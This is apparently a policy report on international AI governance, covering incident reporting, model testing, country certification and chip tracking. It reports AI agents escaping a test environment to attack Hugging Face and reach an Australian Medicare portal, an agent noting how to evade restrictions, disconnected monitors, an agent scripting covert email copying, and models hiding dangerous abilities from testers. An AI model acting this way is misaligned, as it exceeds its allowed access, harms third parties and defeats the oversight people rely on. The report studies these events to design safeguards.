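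Governments have not always met their duties to report disease outbreaks. On 31 December 2019 the WHO learned from public sources about cases of pneumonia in Wuhan. It asked China for confirmation the next day and got a reply on 3 January, about a day late. By then doctors had been seeing patients for weeks. The WHO could not penalise China for the delay. In November 2021 South Africa quickly reported a new Covid variant, Omicron, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. This showed other governments that reporting promptly could harm their economies.

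ICAO's rules require the country where a plane crashes to investigate. The investigation is meant to prevent another accident and must not assign blame or liability. Countries that registered, designed or built the aircraft can take part. A preliminary report is due within 30 days, and a final one within a year if possible.

Compliance with these rules is also uneven. The airlines' trade association, IATA, has complained that only about half of recent accidents have led to a published final report. In January 2020 Iran denied for three days that it had shot down a Ukrainian airliner.

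The United States has a different system for smaller mistakes. Since 1976 pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If someone reports an accidental breach of the rules within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually not punish them. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The programme has received more than two million reports, which suggests that people will volunteer a great deal of information if it is safe to do so.

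Outsiders can also sometimes tell from fallout, infections or wreckage that a government is hiding an incident. AI incidents may leave less evidence. Hugging Face, for example, could tell that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was.

### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks when some of them escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had stopped the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but at the time it did not know who was responsible.

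*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises the timeline that OpenAI gave in a conference talk. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, still unaware of its own role. On 19 July it identified an attack on its internal systems and started cancelling stolen credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help cancel more of them, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two attacks were the same incident. Wolf and other people familiar with the investigation told Satter and colleagues that the companies first discussed the attack only around 20 July.

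On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and promised a technical report. It published the report on 26 August, 36 days later.

News of the other case took much longer to reach the people affected. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. A government review later found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update.

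Suppose a rule had required OpenAI to notify the victim within 24 hours of learning that its agents were responsible.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learned that it was responsible | 20 July | August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20–21 July | 10 September |
| Deadline under the 24-hour rule | 21 July | Between 2 August and 1 September |
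| Time gained | None | 9 to 39 days |

The rule would have made no difference to Hugging Face, but Australia would have heard between 9 and 39 days sooner. The delay did little known harm, though the Australian government could not have known that in August. The delay also left it less time to find out how the agent got in and whether anyone else had done the same.

Most of the delay in the Australian case came before OpenAI knew of the incident, and a reporting deadline that runs from the company's knowledge would not shorten that part. It could even reward a company for not looking for incidents. A reporting duty therefore needs a duty to monitor agents and keep records, or a deadline that runs from when a competent developer would have noticed the incident.

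In the Hugging Face case, requiring the victim to report might have helped more. If Hugging Face had filed a report by 14 July, an international registry could have asked every developer running cyber tests to check its logs. OpenAI might then have found the cause several days before 20 July. But this depends on developers answering quickly, and even after Hugging Face's public announcement, OpenAI needed three days to find the attack in its own systems.

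A duty to report near misses could have applied even earlier. Satter and colleagues reported that before the attack an agent had left notes about how to escape OpenAI's restrictions, and that monitoring systems had been found disconnected in earlier tests. They could not establish a link with the attack, and OpenAI said their article contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. But an outside body that received such reports could have asked questions before the attack.

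An aviation-style deadline would have had little effect on the full account, because a preliminary report 30 days after OpenAI's announcement would have arrived only six days before OpenAI's. An independent investigator would have made more difference, because they could have examined the events of May and June without asking OpenAI to widen the assignment.

Since January 2026 California has required large AI developers to report certain critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies that follow it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies send these reports to officials in California or Brussels, and an international duty could require those officials to warn other countries, such as Australia.

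### The scientists' letter and the registries that exist

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious security incidents. Their letter, which covers AI systems capable of cyberattacks, recommends that developers report every containment failure and that the registry eventually become public, according to BetaKit. Until governments create the body, developers would adopt strict containment themselves and at first keep frontier models physically cut off from outside networks ("air-gapped"). The signatories consider companies' voluntary commitments insufficient, CNA reported.

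The letter's signatories also blame ordinary carelessness. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes their description of some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who did not sign, has also argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and provide little evidence about existential risk. Even if he is right, this is a weak argument against a registry, since most of the incidents airlines report also involve engineering failure and human error.

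Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, raised a stronger challenge when she told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. That may be true for companies that sell in the EU, but the Panel pointed out in its September brief that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. If ten developers each saw the same unusual kind of escape once a year, each might dismiss it as a fluke, but a shared registry would have ten reports.

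Existing public registries depend mainly on the press. The OECD's monitor, for example, uses AI to summarise news about incidents. Its first entry on the attack, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), did not name OpenAI, because nobody outside the company yet knew of its involvement. A later entry, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), groups together models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and could leave readers thinking that all three companies' models had attacked Hugging Face. The monitor is useful for tracking coverage, but it can't uncover facts that companies keep private.

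Companies have also disclosed more on their own. In September OpenAI described six further cases of worrying behaviour and announced a system for disclosing such incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. On 18 November it disclosed that some weeks earlier an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient (Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*). OpenAI deserves some credit for this, since few companies would admit to something so embarrassing and so easy to hide. But it still decides what to disclose and when, and its competitors need not follow its example.

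A registry also needs a common definition of an incident. On 16 October three US agencies published voluntary practices on "control incidents", which are significant actions by highly capable agents that break the limits on their task or on human oversight, when neither an operator nor an attacker told them to. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* suggests that each report should cover the agent's assignment, the limit it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and its effects. The article shows why raw counts can mislead. Britain's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs, but it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. Ranking organisations by number of incidents would make those that tested hardest and reported most honestly look the worst.

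### Secrets, security and lawsuits

Companies have real reasons to fear disclosure. A detailed report might reveal how a company trains its models or describe a weakness that other attackers could use before anyone repairs it. Lawyers could also use the report as evidence. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the incident led to an official investigation in Alabama.

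Confidential filing addresses much of the concern about trade secrets, because a regulator usually needs to know what the agent did and which safeguard failed, but often doesn't need to know the training method. In a paper described by Biometric Update, the researcher Federico Fusco proposes confidential notification to a regulator when a sufficiently capable model could expose others to serious cyber risks, even if no incident has occurred. Delayed publication helps with security, and there is precedent for it in software, where people who discover a flaw often wait to publish the details until the company has repaired it. The scientists' letter leaves room for such a delay by calling for reports to become public "eventually".

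An international registry would be a very attractive target for spies, because it would contain unrepaired weaknesses in the world's leading AI systems. Neither the United States nor China would want to send details of a weakness to an office that employed the other's nationals. Companies could instead give full details to their national regulator, which would send the international body a short notice describing the kind of failure, who was affected and what other developers should check. A government could still protect its own company by leaving something out, but this would be riskier if the international body had the right to act on reports from employees, victims and other governments, as the WHO can act on unofficial reports of disease.

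Fear of liability also affects whether people report at all. Suppose that reporting an incident publicly would cost a company $50 million in lost business and lawsuits. If it hides the incident, there is a 20% chance that the truth comes out anyway, and then it loses the same $50 million plus any fine. Hiding pays unless

*0.2 × (50 + fine) > 50*

so the fine has to exceed $200 million. If confidential filing cuts the cost of reporting to $5 million, hiding is the worse choice even without a fine, because its expected cost is $10 million. But if the chance of discovery is only 5%, the company will report only if the fine exceeds $50 million. These numbers are invented, but they show that confidentiality can make a smaller penalty effective and that well-hidden incidents still need one.

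Full immunity would go too far, because a company could avoid paying for serious negligence by reporting it. Aviation offers a reasonable compromise. Airlines must report accidents, and victims can still sue, but staff who voluntarily report smaller mistakes get protection. AI developers would likewise have to report escapes from containment and unauthorised access to other people's systems. They could report lesser surprises voluntarily, and regulators would promise not to use those reports to punish them.

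Governments will probably insist on leaving out military systems, as they did for nuclear weapons in 1986. But if a military AI agent accidentally broke into another country's hospitals, the government operating it would have a strong reason to notify that country quickly, because the victim might otherwise mistake the accident for an attack.

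## Safety standards and testing of AI models

Reporting duties help governments learn from failures, but some failures would be so damaging that governments would want to prevent them. Many proposals for an AI body therefore also call for pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. The designers of a testing system have to settle five questions in turn.

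| Link in the chain | Voluntary version | Compulsory version |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | The developer decides which models to submit | A law covers every model above a stated amount of training compute or a capability threshold |
| What do testers look for? | Whatever the developer and the testers agree on | A law names the dangers, and a regulator approves the methods |
| What access do they get? | Whatever the developer offers, for as long as it likes | A regulator can demand documents, the model and sometimes its source code |
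| Who judges the result? | The developer, or an assessor of its choice | A regulator, which can appoint its own experts |
| Can anyone refuse release? | Only the developer | A regulator can forbid release or order the developer to withdraw the model |

Most real systems combine compulsory duties with voluntary cooperation, and a weakness in one part can make the rest ineffective. For example, a developer could submit every model for testing, open its files to testers, and still release a model after an alarming result.

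A rule could combine compute and capability thresholds. Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how many operations it will take and can warn a regulator. Compute could therefore determine which models need a test, and capability could determine what the developer must do afterwards.

### What companies have promised

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested frontier models before release for more than two years, but it has no legal power to demand access to them (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also started without this power. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before and after release, but *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) noted that these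 agreements had no legal force.

Voluntary testing has produced results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. The International AI Safety Report (2026) states that several companies added stronger safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. In a framework, a company explains which severe dangers it watches for, what level of risk it considers intolerable, and what it will do as a model approaches that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits.

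The twenty companies had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), published shortly before the network first met in November 2024, identified only three published frameworks, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. By March 2025 the research group METR counted twelve. The public deadline probably helped, but eight of the twenty companies had still not published anything that METR counted.

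Checking whether a company follows its framework is much harder than checking whether it has published one. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026, adds outside auditors. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, which evidently discusses the same document under another name, lists four commitments. Each company must set up strong internal controls, give a team the power to run them, hire an outside auditor to check the controls and the team, and appoint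 a board committee to oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

CNA noted that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company for breaking a public promise. Cato also likes that companies can choose auditors without a government licence. This makes the scheme flexible, but auditors who want to be rehired have a reason to be lenient.

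OpenAI has since named its first four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the study, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training, and can talk to the engineers. They can learn far more this way than by questioning a finished model. Apollo, for example, will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. But OpenAI chose the assessors, and the accord leaves release decisions to the companies.

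The US government has sometimes made that decision itself. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would approve customers one at a time. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, called this the clearest sign yet that the United States had a licensing system for frontier models. He was glad the government had acted, but pointed out that it had no defined standards for deciding when a model was safe to release. A developer in this position is almost compelled to comply, but cannot find out in advance what it has to prove. The Cato Institute similarly complains that the accord does not explain when or why the government may intervene.

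### The network of institutes

Countries can rely on each other's test results only if their testers work in similar ways. Ten members set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes for this purpose in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

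The network's members have published three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. The network then ran an exercise on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025 and one on AI agents in July 2025. The United States did not take part in the exercise on agents. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined what each institute did in all three and found no later published exercise.

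The exercise on agents had two parts. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. In Singapore's part, two models acted as agents in nine languages while two other models judged their behaviour. People then reviewed the same behaviour and could refer to the models' verdicts. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that the members were more interested in problems with the method than in the models' scores, because the testing of agents was so new.

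In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on best practice, intended for outside evaluators. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, draw out the most that a model can do, keep records and find errors. Drawing out a model's full abilities matters because a careless tester can mistake a dangerous model for a weak one.

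This work could also influence binding rules. The EU's AI Office, which regulates general-purpose models, was one of three members that ran the cyber tests on agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). If the Office later has to decide whether a company tested a model properly, it can use methods it helped to develop.

But the network cannot make a developer submit a model for testing. Adan and colleagues point out that companies may be less willing to let any institute test their models if they expect it to share the results with others. A legal duty to submit models would prevent companies from refusing. Governments would still have their own reasons for secrecy, particularly about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

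### How Britain lost early access and regained it

In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models.

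Anthropic had not given UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which Anthropic said was available only to some US organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

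The Telegraph then reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position. Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* described this as a softer American stance on international safety work. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the change the next day. When Bloomberg asked him how long it would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

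Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was probably longer for Anthropic's models, since de Zoete had acknowledged the lack of access to Mythos 5.1 before Politico published its story.

The dispute shows that voluntary access can disappear quickly, but a British law might not have prevented this, because the companies' own government had asked them to hold back. If Britain had required testing before any model went on sale there, the companies could have satisfied both governments by releasing their models in Britain later, or not at all. Britain would have needed a commitment from the United States not to obstruct the tests, which an international agreement could provide.

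The two governments settled the matter within weeks, much faster than most treaty disputes are settled. This speed counts in favour of the voluntary system. By 1 December, UK AISI was publishing test results for GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act is the most developed compulsory system for frontier models. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

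The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can add models trained with less compute if their capabilities or reach justify it. It can also change the threshold without a new law, although the European Parliament or the member governments can object.

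Developers of these models must test them with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. The code names four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories agree to send the Commission a safety report around the time of release and, in most cases, to bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused and must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

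The Act lets developers release a model without prior permission, and they are the first to judge their own results. The Commission can then demand information, test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and if necessary ask for access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

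It is too early to know how firmly the Commission will use these powers. The Act also applies to developers mainly through what they offer in the EU. It largely leaves out models that a company uses only for its own research, and it exempts military systems. These limits weaken Henna Virkkunen's claim that the Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI, since agents can escape while a developer is still testing them.

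In the United States, California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and New York will do so from January 2027, but neither state requires them to get a licence before they release a model.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

The EU can set terms for its own market. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a way for many countries to do this together. Their system, which they call jurisdictional certification, would work in five steps:

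1. States agree on minimum standards for the oversight of frontier models.
2. Each country puts the standards into its own law, and its own regulator deals with the companies.
3. An International AI Organisation examines how well the country meets the standards, and certifies the country if it does.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop exporting specialised chips to them.
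5. After a transition period, a country must have these trade restrictions in its own law to keep its certificate.

The fifth step addresses a common weakness of sanctions. Suppose 20 certified countries agree to stop buying AI from a country without a certificate. Each would normally gain by continuing to buy while the others kept to the ban, so the ban might soon collapse. Under the fifth step, a country that kept buying would lose its own certificate and face a ban from the other 19. Trager and colleagues note that this reverses the usual problem, because states would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules.

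The system has other attractions for governments. Foreign inspectors would not need to enter a country's AI laboratories, which would reduce the risk that they steal secrets. A country with few experts could ask the international organisation to monitor companies on its behalf. A small group of countries could start the system without waiting for everyone else.

Joining would be voluntary for states, with pressure to join coming from a market-access condition, as it does with the FATF. But companies in certified countries would face binding national laws. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid it by putting a dangerous project under military control. A certificate would describe the quality of a country's oversight, but a well-regarded regulator can still approve a dangerous product, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

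### If a leading AI state refuses

President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" in September 2026, according to Business Standard. If the United States refused to join, certified countries would have to decide whether to stop buying the American models that many of their companies use.

Suppose American developers sell AI services to certified countries for $40 billion a year and spend $25 billion providing them. If those countries banned the services, the developers would lose $15 billion a year in profit. If the services were worth $60 billion to customers, the customers would lose $20 billion, so the countries imposing the ban would lose more than the country they wanted to influence. But if customers could switch to certified suppliers and keep $15 billion of the benefit, they would lose only $5 billion. Although these figures are invented, they show that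 the strength of the threat depends heavily on whether certified countries have good alternatives.

The United States could also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. Trager and colleagues suggest withholding chips from uncertified countries to put pressure on them, but this would be difficult to do to the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips. Taiwan, which makes the chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines that produce them, have some leverage, but both depend on American military support.

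A refusal by China would raise different problems. Several leading Chinese developers publish their model weights, so people abroad can download the models without buying anything. Customs officers would also find it very hard to tell whether a manufacturer had used a Chinese model to design a car. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so threatening to cut them off would have less effect.

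Certification would probably work much better on smaller countries than on the leading AI states. It could stop a developer from escaping strict rules by moving to a country with lax ones, because the developer would lose its customers in certified countries. If the United States and China both joined, few other countries could realistically stay out. So the system could help spread rules that the leading AI states had already accepted, but it would put little pressure on those states to accept them.

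### An authority run by developers

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to later reports summarised in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

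The companies based their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers. By law, most brokers who deal with the public must join FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the industry. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. By contrast, the planned AI authority would have no government oversight, and its enforcement powers are undecided. The companies had reportedly wanted federal oversight, but that version stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration.

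Critics of self-regulation such as Bill Gates therefore have a good case, even if the companies did not choose to operate without a public supervisor. Developers have a commercial interest in tests that their next model will pass. The largest may also prefer rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Even a sincere attempt to be strict could conflict with competition law, because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products may look like a cartel.

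Developers often know more than regulators about how their models fail, and they could revise a test quickly. A public body could use that knowledge without letting developers make the final decision. For example, the industry authority could draft the tests, and independent experts could approve them and add harder ones. The International AI Organisation could refuse to certify a country that left the design and approval of tests entirely to its companies.

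### Tests that go out of date

UK AISI spent five months building a cyberattack test called Zero Energy, which simulates the computer network of a company with sensitive research. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time UK AISI used it, in just over five hours and without human help. A real company might be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no human defenders and the usual safeguards against helping attackers were absent. But once a model can complete a test, the test can no longer measure how much more the model could do.

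Testers can also miss dangers. The International AI Safety Report warns that some models can tell when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Suppose that 20 out of 100 models have a dangerous ability and that a test detects it 80% of the time, with no false alarms. The test catches 16 of them and passes the other 84 models, 4 of which (about 5%) are dangerous. If models learn to hide the ability and the detection rate falls to 40%, the test passes 92 models, 12 of which (about 13%) are dangerous. In both cases, a model that passes is less likely to be dangerous than an untested one, but passing does not show that it is safe.

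This is a strong argument against writing particular tests into a treaty. If states had agreed on Zero Energy as their standard, it would have been out of date before they could ratify the treaty. But it is also an argument for an international body, because someone has to keep replacing the tests, and it would be wasteful for every country to spend five months building its own.

A treaty could deal with both points by fixing only the duties unlikely to go out of date: submitting a model, giving testers access and waiting for their result. It could let a technical body choose the tests and revise them by majority vote. States may hesitate to accept tests that nobody has written yet. ICAO handles this by letting states opt out of most new standards, but for AI the state most likely to opt out might be the one whose company built a dangerous model. The treaty could at least require that state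 to announce its decision, so that others could keep the model out of their markets.

The power to refuse release needs particular care while tests are this unreliable. A false alarm could keep a useful model off the market, and a developer would have good grounds to challenge a permanent ban based on a single doubtful result. A short compulsory delay would be easier to defend because it would give the developer time to fix the problem and independent testers time to check the finding.

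## Control of dual-use chips, data centres and model weights

A testing rule works only if the regulator knows a model exists. Developers can keep code, data and finished models on ordinary drives, where inspectors are unlikely to find them. But training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and chips are physical objects that regulators can count. This is the main reason proposals for compulsory control of AI usually start with compute.

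Very few companies can make these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that AI chips need. A few governments could therefore require these companies to register almost every new AI chip, whether or not the buyers cooperated.

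### From the factory to the data centre

An international body could record each chip's serial number at the factory, and each owner would then have to report selling, moving or scrapping the chip. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in a large plant, where some of the material stays in the pipes as residue. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today. But a registry would still miss chips from known factories in countries that didn't take part. If China stayed out, for example, the registry would miss the AI chips that China's SMIC makes for Huawei without ASML's most advanced machines.

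Chips are harder to track once they leave the factory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that the United States could introduce within about a year, and suggests that an international agreement could later use them too. Nvidia, which designs most advanced AI chips, sells some directly to customers, but others pass through server builders, distributors and many small resellers. An auditor can trace a sample of chips through invoices, shipping records and warehouse logs. Avellar and Grunewald consider this a weak check on its own, because smugglers can forge documents and hide behind shell companies.

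They rate random return requests much more highly, although no export authority uses them yet. A registry would pick serial numbers at random and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby office, such as an embassy, within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had smuggled the chips abroad would struggle to get them back in time. If a company with 10,000 chips has secretly moved 1,000 of them, a request for 20 chips has an 88% chance of including at least one of the missing ones. If it has moved only 100, the chance falls to 18%, so this method is much better at catching large-scale smuggling.

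Inspectors can also visit data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart judge that inspections could start immediately, with inspectors counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. The obstacle is getting permission to enter.

A count of serial numbers can be badly wrong. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men allegedly replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas bearing copied labels and serial numbers. One man allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors would therefore need to switch servers on and check the cryptographic identity inside each chip, which is much harder to fake than a label.

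A trusted server can use the same identity to check a chip's location remotely. The server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km. Singapore and Hong Kong are about 2,600 km apart, so a chip in Hong Kong could not answer a server in Singapore in less than 26 milliseconds.

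Engineers have tested a basic version on Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the software would cost less than $1 million to write and the servers would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year to run. The check doesn't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and someone who took over a trusted server could falsify the results.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But US congressman Bill Foster has said Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but its work on the technology suggests that cost and customers'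 objections are bigger obstacles than technical difficulty.

### Checking what the chips do

A chip in the right building may still be doing forbidden work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four questions:

- Did the owner do the work it declared?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the declared chips do anything else?
- Does anyone have a large group of undeclared chips?

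A cheat needs to get past only the weakest of these checks.

Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to answer the questions. Chips could keep a secure log of their own activity. Devices on the cables could record what chips send each other. Or inspectors could measure the electricity that the chips use and repeat part of the declared work. For a training run, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals, and inspectors would pick one interval at random and rerun it on chips they trust. If they got a different model, the developer would have to explain why.

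None of these technical methods can yet withstand a determined government. Baker and colleagues think that states could rely sooner on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and their own intelligence agencies, though it is unclear how much these would catch.

| Stage | What a body could do | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Register each chip | Feasible with today's few suppliers | Misses factories in countries that stay out |
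| Sale and shipping | Trace documents and check buyers | Partly in use | Forged papers and shell companies |
| Data centre | Count and test chips on site | In use for some exports | Labour, cost and access |
| Data centre | Measure the delay in chips' replies | Prototype | Works only on connected chips |
| Training run | Keep logs, monitor cables, measure power and rerun work | Research needed | Determined states could evade current versions |
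| All stages | Protect whistleblowers and interview staff | Could start soon | Depends on what staff know and are willing to tell |

### A training run in numbers

Some arithmetic shows what inspectors might notice. In training, an H100-class chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP:

*10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours*

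*70 million chip-hours ÷ 30,000 chips ≈ 2,300 hours, or about 96 days*

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 such chips draw about 10 megawatts (MW), so 30,000 would draw about 30 MW and use roughly 70 gigawatt-hours over the run. The developer would have to buy or rent the chips, find the electricity and install large cooling equipment. Any of these could attract attention, and satellites could probably see the cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size.

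The next table changes the example but keeps the run at 96 days. The illustrative assumptions are that a newer chip is three times as fast and draws 1.5 times as much power, and that better methods need a third as many operations to train an equally capable model.

| Case | Operations | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10²⁶ | 30,000 | 30 MW |
| Newer chips | 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 15 MW |
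| Better training methods | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 10 MW |
| Newer chips and better methods | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,300 | 5 MW |
| Original run spread over ten sites | 10²⁶ | 3,000 at each site | 3 MW at each site |

A developer with better methods can train an equally capable model without reaching a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If it also uses newer chips, its data centre becomes small enough for satellites to miss. A run spread over ten sites still exceeds the threshold in total, but each site is hard to find. Training across distant sites is slower and more complicated, but Scher and Thiergart expect developers to try it if an agreement prohibits large runs. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether states could hide chips under the sea, although it is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater site big enough for frontier training.

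Large developers create a different problem because they can finish a training run quickly. Baker and colleagues note that by early 2025, frontier development was approaching the use of hundreds of thousands of chips. On 200,000 H100-class chips, the run in the example would take only about two weeks, so an inspector who visited once a month could miss it. Continuous monitoring or a duty to declare runs in advance would avoid this.

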